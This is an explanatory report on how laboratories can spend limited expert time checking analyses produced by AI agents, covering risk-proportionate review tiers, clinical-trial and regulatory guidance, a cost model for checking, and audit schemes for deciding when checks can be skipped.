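Expert checking can leave most of the speedup intact when a computer can test the result against something independent, such as reference code, an exact identity or a measured running time, because checking then takes a small fraction of the original work. The evidence that people save time on such tasks is fairly good, since METR's newest experiment timed them at work. How much they save compared with working by hand is less certain, because it still depends on estimates like Schwartz's.

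For work that requires many judgments and has no known answer, the evidence suggests that checking becomes the limiting step. GDPval is the closest guide, although it covers office work. Review took 27% of the original time in GDPval, and the share could be much higher for an analysis in which an expert has to reconsider every choice. Even so, an expert who only had to review GPT-5's drafts would save 72% of the original time.

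An expert who knows the material well and works quickly by hand has the least to gain, as with the programmers in METR's first trial. For a short one-off analysis in a familiar field, specifying the task and checking the result could easily take longer than doing the analysis by hand. Newer models have probably made such cases less common, but METR's second experiment can't show by how much.

The view that AI reviewers should do most of the checking has the least evidence about time. The mathematics tests of the OSVerify system, for example, counted wrong solutions but did not measure how long experts spent. AI review also adds time and expense even when it finds nothing. In a small comparison by Lijo, a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted 20 financial briefs for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review, and Sonnet 5.5 also wrote the same briefs alone. No errors got through either way, but using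 both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as using Sonnet 5.5 alone.

The cheaper model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the reviewer had nothing to find. At the costs Lijo assumed, 67 audited briefs without an error would have been enough to justify skipping the review. AI reviewers are therefore most likely to save time where a laboratory has many similar results, a fair number of which are wrong, and a program or known answer can settle the reviewer's objections without an expert.

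## Where to spend limited expert time

Most laboratories have too few expert hours to check every result thoroughly, and many results don't need it. If a plot for a group meeting is wrong, the group wastes an hour or two. If the main result of a clinical trial is wrong, doctors may give patients the wrong drug for years. In risk-proportionate checking, a laboratory sorts its analyses into tiers and spends most of its checking time on the highest. The tier depends on:

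- how likely the analysis is to contain an error;
- how much harm an error would do;
- how soon someone would notice it anyway;
- whether the laboratory could withdraw the result.

A wrong ranking of drug candidates does little harm if the next step is a one-day test that would expose it, but much more if the next step is a month-long experiment. A journal can correct a paper, though other researchers may already have relied on it, while a dose can't be taken back once a patient has received it.

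### A scheme from British clinical trials

Clinical trials offer a well-developed example from before AI agents. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent out in October 2017 and answered by 31 of the UK's 48 registered clinical trials units. Of these units, 97% routinely validated the programs for their final analyses, and 57% did so for interim analyses, which statisticians run while a trial continues.

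Twenty-four units (77%) used independent programming, mostly for the primary outcome, the main measure of whether a treatment works. Only three of the 24 considered whether to use independent programming, or how extensively, as part of a formal risk assessment.

Concentrating on the primary outcome is easy to justify because it is the result most likely to change medical practice. But Gamble and colleagues point out that greater risks may lie elsewhere, such as in complex derivations. In two workshops, the second with an inspector from the UK regulator, they developed a scheme that sorts programs by purpose and rates the impact and likelihood of an error in each.

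| Purpose of the program | Impact of an error | Likelihood | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning patients to treatments at random | Catastrophic | Unlikely | Always validate, with more effort for more complex methods |
| Exploring the data | Minor | Unlikely | None |
| Finding errors in the data | Moderate | Possible | Run it on altered data to see whether it flags the right problems |
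| Deriving new variables and patient groups | Major | Possible | Independent programming if complex, otherwise compare with raw data and review the code |
| Monitoring the trial | Major | Possible | Independent programming for key decisions and safety, none for simple recruitment counts |
| Interim and final analysis | Major or catastrophic | Possible | Independent programming for the primary outcome, safety and complex secondary outcomes |

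The ratings are illustrative, and two of them need rethinking when an agent writes the code. Exploratory programs need no validation in this scheme, but statisticians write them to get to know their data, which Gamble and colleagues consider essential to a good analysis. If an agent draws the plots and nobody looks at them, nobody gains that knowledge. The scheme rates an error in random assignment "unlikely" because units reuse validated programs or standard commands. That reason no longer holds if an agent writes a new program for each trial.

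### What regulators recommend

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) assesses the risk of using an AI model by how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. A mistake could be life-threatening, so the risk is high.

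In another example, AI checks whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume is also serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the FDA rates the risk as medium. Similarly, an independent check of the agent's result can move an analysis to a lower tier, even though an error would do just as much harm.

The FDA's draft guidance excludes drug discovery. For high-risk models, the FDA may also ask for details of the training data, which a laboratory using a commercial agent usually cannot provide. The FDA web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which lists publications from 2026, still calls the guidance a draft.

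The regulator's joint principles with the European Medicines Agency, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), apply more directly to AI-run analyses because they cover AI that generates or analyzes evidence about drugs. They recommend proportionate validation and oversight, traceable records of analytical decisions, and periodic re-evaluation, but don't specify how much checking is proportionate.

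General rules for clinical trials also matter. The FDA issued its final version of the updated international guideline, ICH E6(R3), in September 2025, according to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline* describes a new section on keeping effort proportionate to risk. SelectScience's *International Council for Harmonization updates Good Clinical Practice guideline* reports that it calls for documented quality control of statistical programming, which presumably applies whether a person or an agent wrote the program.

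European regulators have proposed stricter rules for drug manufacturing. The draft would bar large language models from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (November 2026). It would allow simpler models in those uses, and a company could test them less if a person reviews their output, but the company would then have to monitor how consistently that person works.

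### Three results and how long to check them

Lijo's model gives a rough idea of how much checking might be proportionate. Suppose 10% of an agent's analyses contain an error, which takes half an hour to find on average and an hour to repair. The table applies the model's formulas to three results, with an assumed cost for an error that goes undetected. The last two columns include checking, repairs and the later cost of undetected errors.

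| Result | Cost of an escaped error | Error rate below which checking isn't worth it | Best checking time | Average total without a check | Average total with the best check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory plot | 2 hours | 50% | None | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours |
| A paper's main result | 41 hours | 1.25% | 1.0 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.6 hours |
| A trial's primary outcome | 1,001 hours | 0.05% | 2.6 hours | 100 hours | 3.2 hours |

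If a laboratory has 20 such plots, four papers and one trial, the best checking times add up to 6.8 hours, and the average total is about 14 hours. If it spreads the 6.8 hours evenly instead, each result gets 16 minutes and the average total rises to about 78 hours, mostly because errors in the trial go undetected.

An error in the trial costs 24 times as much as one in the paper but justifies only about 2.5 times as much checking, because after 2.6 hours the reviewer has a 99.5% chance of having found any error they can notice.

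Suppose 1% of trial analyses contain an error that this reviewer would never notice. The average loss from such errors is 10 hours per trial, and more reading by the same reviewer won't reduce it. A different kind of check that caught half of them would be worth up to 5 hours of expert time for the trial, but only about 12 minutes for the paper. For the highest tier, adding a second implementation or another expert is therefore better than having the same person read for longer.

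The plot gets no check only because its errors take half an hour to find. If they took two minutes to find, the best check would be a careful look of about two minutes. Hours are a poor measure of harm to patients, so a laboratory should give errors in a trial's analysis much more weight if they could injure someone. Ten times the weight would add a little over an hour of checking.

### Earning the right to skip a check

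A laboratory can stop checking an agent's work once it has good evidence that the error rate is below the limit in the table. For 95% confidence, it needs to audit a number of analyses equal to about three divided by that limit, and find no errors. That is about 240 analyses for the paper, 6,000 for the trial, and five for the plot. In each case, the analyses need to be of the same kind and done by the same model.

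A laboratory that runs five analyses of one kind a week would need about 11 months to collect 240 audits and 23 years to collect 6,000. So it cannot realistically collect enough to justify skipping checks on a trial's primary outcome. Within 30 audits, it could justify skipping checks only where a missed error would waste about 6 hours or less.

The audits must also be thorough. In the model, a one-hour check misses about one error in eight, so the laboratory would need about 274 clean checks of that length instead of 240.

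Even a good agent can fail this test. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time is within the paper's limit of 1.25%, but it has only a 9% chance of completing 240 audits without an error. With an error rate of 0.1%, its chance is 79%. A laboratory could choose a longer test that allows one error in about 380 audits. It should choose before starting, because giving an agent the longer test after it has failed the shorter one makes it easier for a bad agent to pass.

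The laboratory can save some time before it reaches 240 clean audits. After 60, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%, and the best check of a paper's main result takes 42 minutes instead of 62. After 120, the best check takes 21 minutes. But a 21-minute check finds only half of the errors, so the laboratory still needs some full audits to know whether the agent remains reliable.

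### When the model or the data change

The count of clean audits applies only to the model that did the work, so strictly speaking it restarts at zero when the developer updates the model. A new version may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. Under the FDA's draft, a company may have to repeat some of the assessment, including testing, depending on the size of the change and its effect on performance.

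A laboratory that has kept its audited analyses can retest much faster. It can have the new model redo all 240 and use a program to compare the results with the confirmed ones, so that an expert looks only at the differences. The new model must not have access to the old results. Some fresh audits are still necessary because new analyses may differ from the old ones.

New instructions, tools or data sources can matter as much as a new model. The consultant writing for Pharmaceutical Online describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of incidents at drug factories. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, where the words it relied on, such as "sterile", were missing, it rated every incident medium or low, although some were high-risk. The quality team approved each rating because it looked plausible. The company now requires a formal assessment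 before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

Adding glucose data from a third hospital could be a similar change for an AI-run analysis. Even if many audits found no errors in the analysis of the first two hospitals' data, they would not show how the agent handles the third hospital's units.

### Random audits

If a laboratory checks only its highest tiers, it won't notice when the agent gets worse at work in the lower tiers. The laboratory should fully audit a small random sample from every tier, chosen after the agent has finished. If an audit takes an hour, auditing one exploratory plot in 20 adds three minutes per plot on average. If an AI filter such as OSVerify, from Nie and colleagues, decides which results reach an expert, the sample should include results it passed and results it rejected.

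Auditing a small sample detects a rise in errors slowly. If an update raises the error rate to 10% and the laboratory audits one analysis in ten, it will audit its first faulty analysis only after about 100 analyses, on average. It should then recheck the other results of that kind produced since the update, because some of them probably contain errors too.

Auditing results one at a time can also miss a pattern. In the factory case, the consultant and the company found the problem only when they compared several months of ratings from different sites. A scientist could plot every hospital's average glucose on one page, where a value 18 times smaller than the others would be obvious.

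### When two checks disagree

Sometimes a result passes one check and fails another. For example, an AI reviewer may object to an analysis that passed all its tests, or a second implementation may give a different number. A laboratory needs to set a rule for handling these conflicts in advance, or a busy scientist may accept the more convenient answer.

If the agent's result is wrong half the time after such a disagreement, the best checking time rises from 1.0 to 1.8 hours for the paper and from 2.6 to 3.5 hours for the trial. For the exploratory plot, a check would barely be worth the time it takes, so the scientist could discard the plot or mark it as disputed instead.

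The actual search may be shorter, because a disagreement shows where to look. An agent can find the earliest step at which the two versions differ, such as a join that produces different row counts. Someone who knows the study then decides which version follows the specification. If the specification allows both, the question is about method. The laboratory should then ask two experts to judge it separately, since one expert's verdict on a method is often unreliable. Asking a third AI model to choose between the versions is less useful, because models share some of their mistakes.

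### Problems with sorting by risk

One objection is that a laboratory has to choose the tier before it knows what the error is. In the eye-disease study by Wu and colleagues, some mistakes barely changed the results, but the mistakes in one run reversed a finding. Nobody could have known beforehand which kind a run would contain.

The loss from an error shown in the table therefore has to be an average over possible errors, and a laboratory can easily misjudge it. Suppose the loss from an error in the paper is about ten times what the laboratory assumed. It then checks for 1 hour instead of 2.2 and loses an average of 3.3 hours per paper. If it makes the opposite mistake and checks for 2.2 hours when 1 would do, it loses about 0.7 hours, so the higher tier is the better choice when in doubt.

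Assigning tiers also takes time from the same experts. Gamble and colleagues acknowledge that their risk assessment needs experienced statisticians, and that some people may see it as extra bureaucracy. A small laboratory could use a default rule for each type of result and discuss only the unusual cases.

Reuse is a more serious problem, because a scientist might copy the patient filter from an unchecked plot into the analysis for a paper, where an error would do far more harm. Participants in the British workshops worried about people reusing even validated programs without thinking. In the example above, checking every plot in advance is worthwhile only if more than about one in ten would otherwise become a paper's main result without being checked. If fewer would, it is better to check a plot when someone wants to use it for something important.

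This works only if people can tell what has been checked. Gamble and colleagues suggest a line under each table in a trial report that gives the program's version, location and validation status. For an AI-run analysis, the line could also give the model's name and the intended use the result was checked for. A scientist who sees "exploratory, not checked" under a plot would know to check it before putting it in a paper.

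The agent's own confidence can also be an unreliable basis for setting the tier. The European manufacturing draft suggests that a model could mark low-confidence results as "undecided" so that a person looks at them. That can help when the model detects its own uncertainty, but the tool at the packaging site gave low risk ratings to incidents it had failed to interpret. The confidence scores of Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's AI reviewers were unreliable too.

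An agent's doubt is a good reason to move an analysis to a higher tier of review, but its confidence is not a reason to move one to a lower tier. A laboratory can test whether that confidence is informative by comparing the error rates of confident and doubtful results in its own random audits. If the agent is wrong in 2% of the analyses it calls certain and 15% of the others, its confidence is useful for that kind of work. With only a few dozen audits, though, a difference that large could be due to chance.
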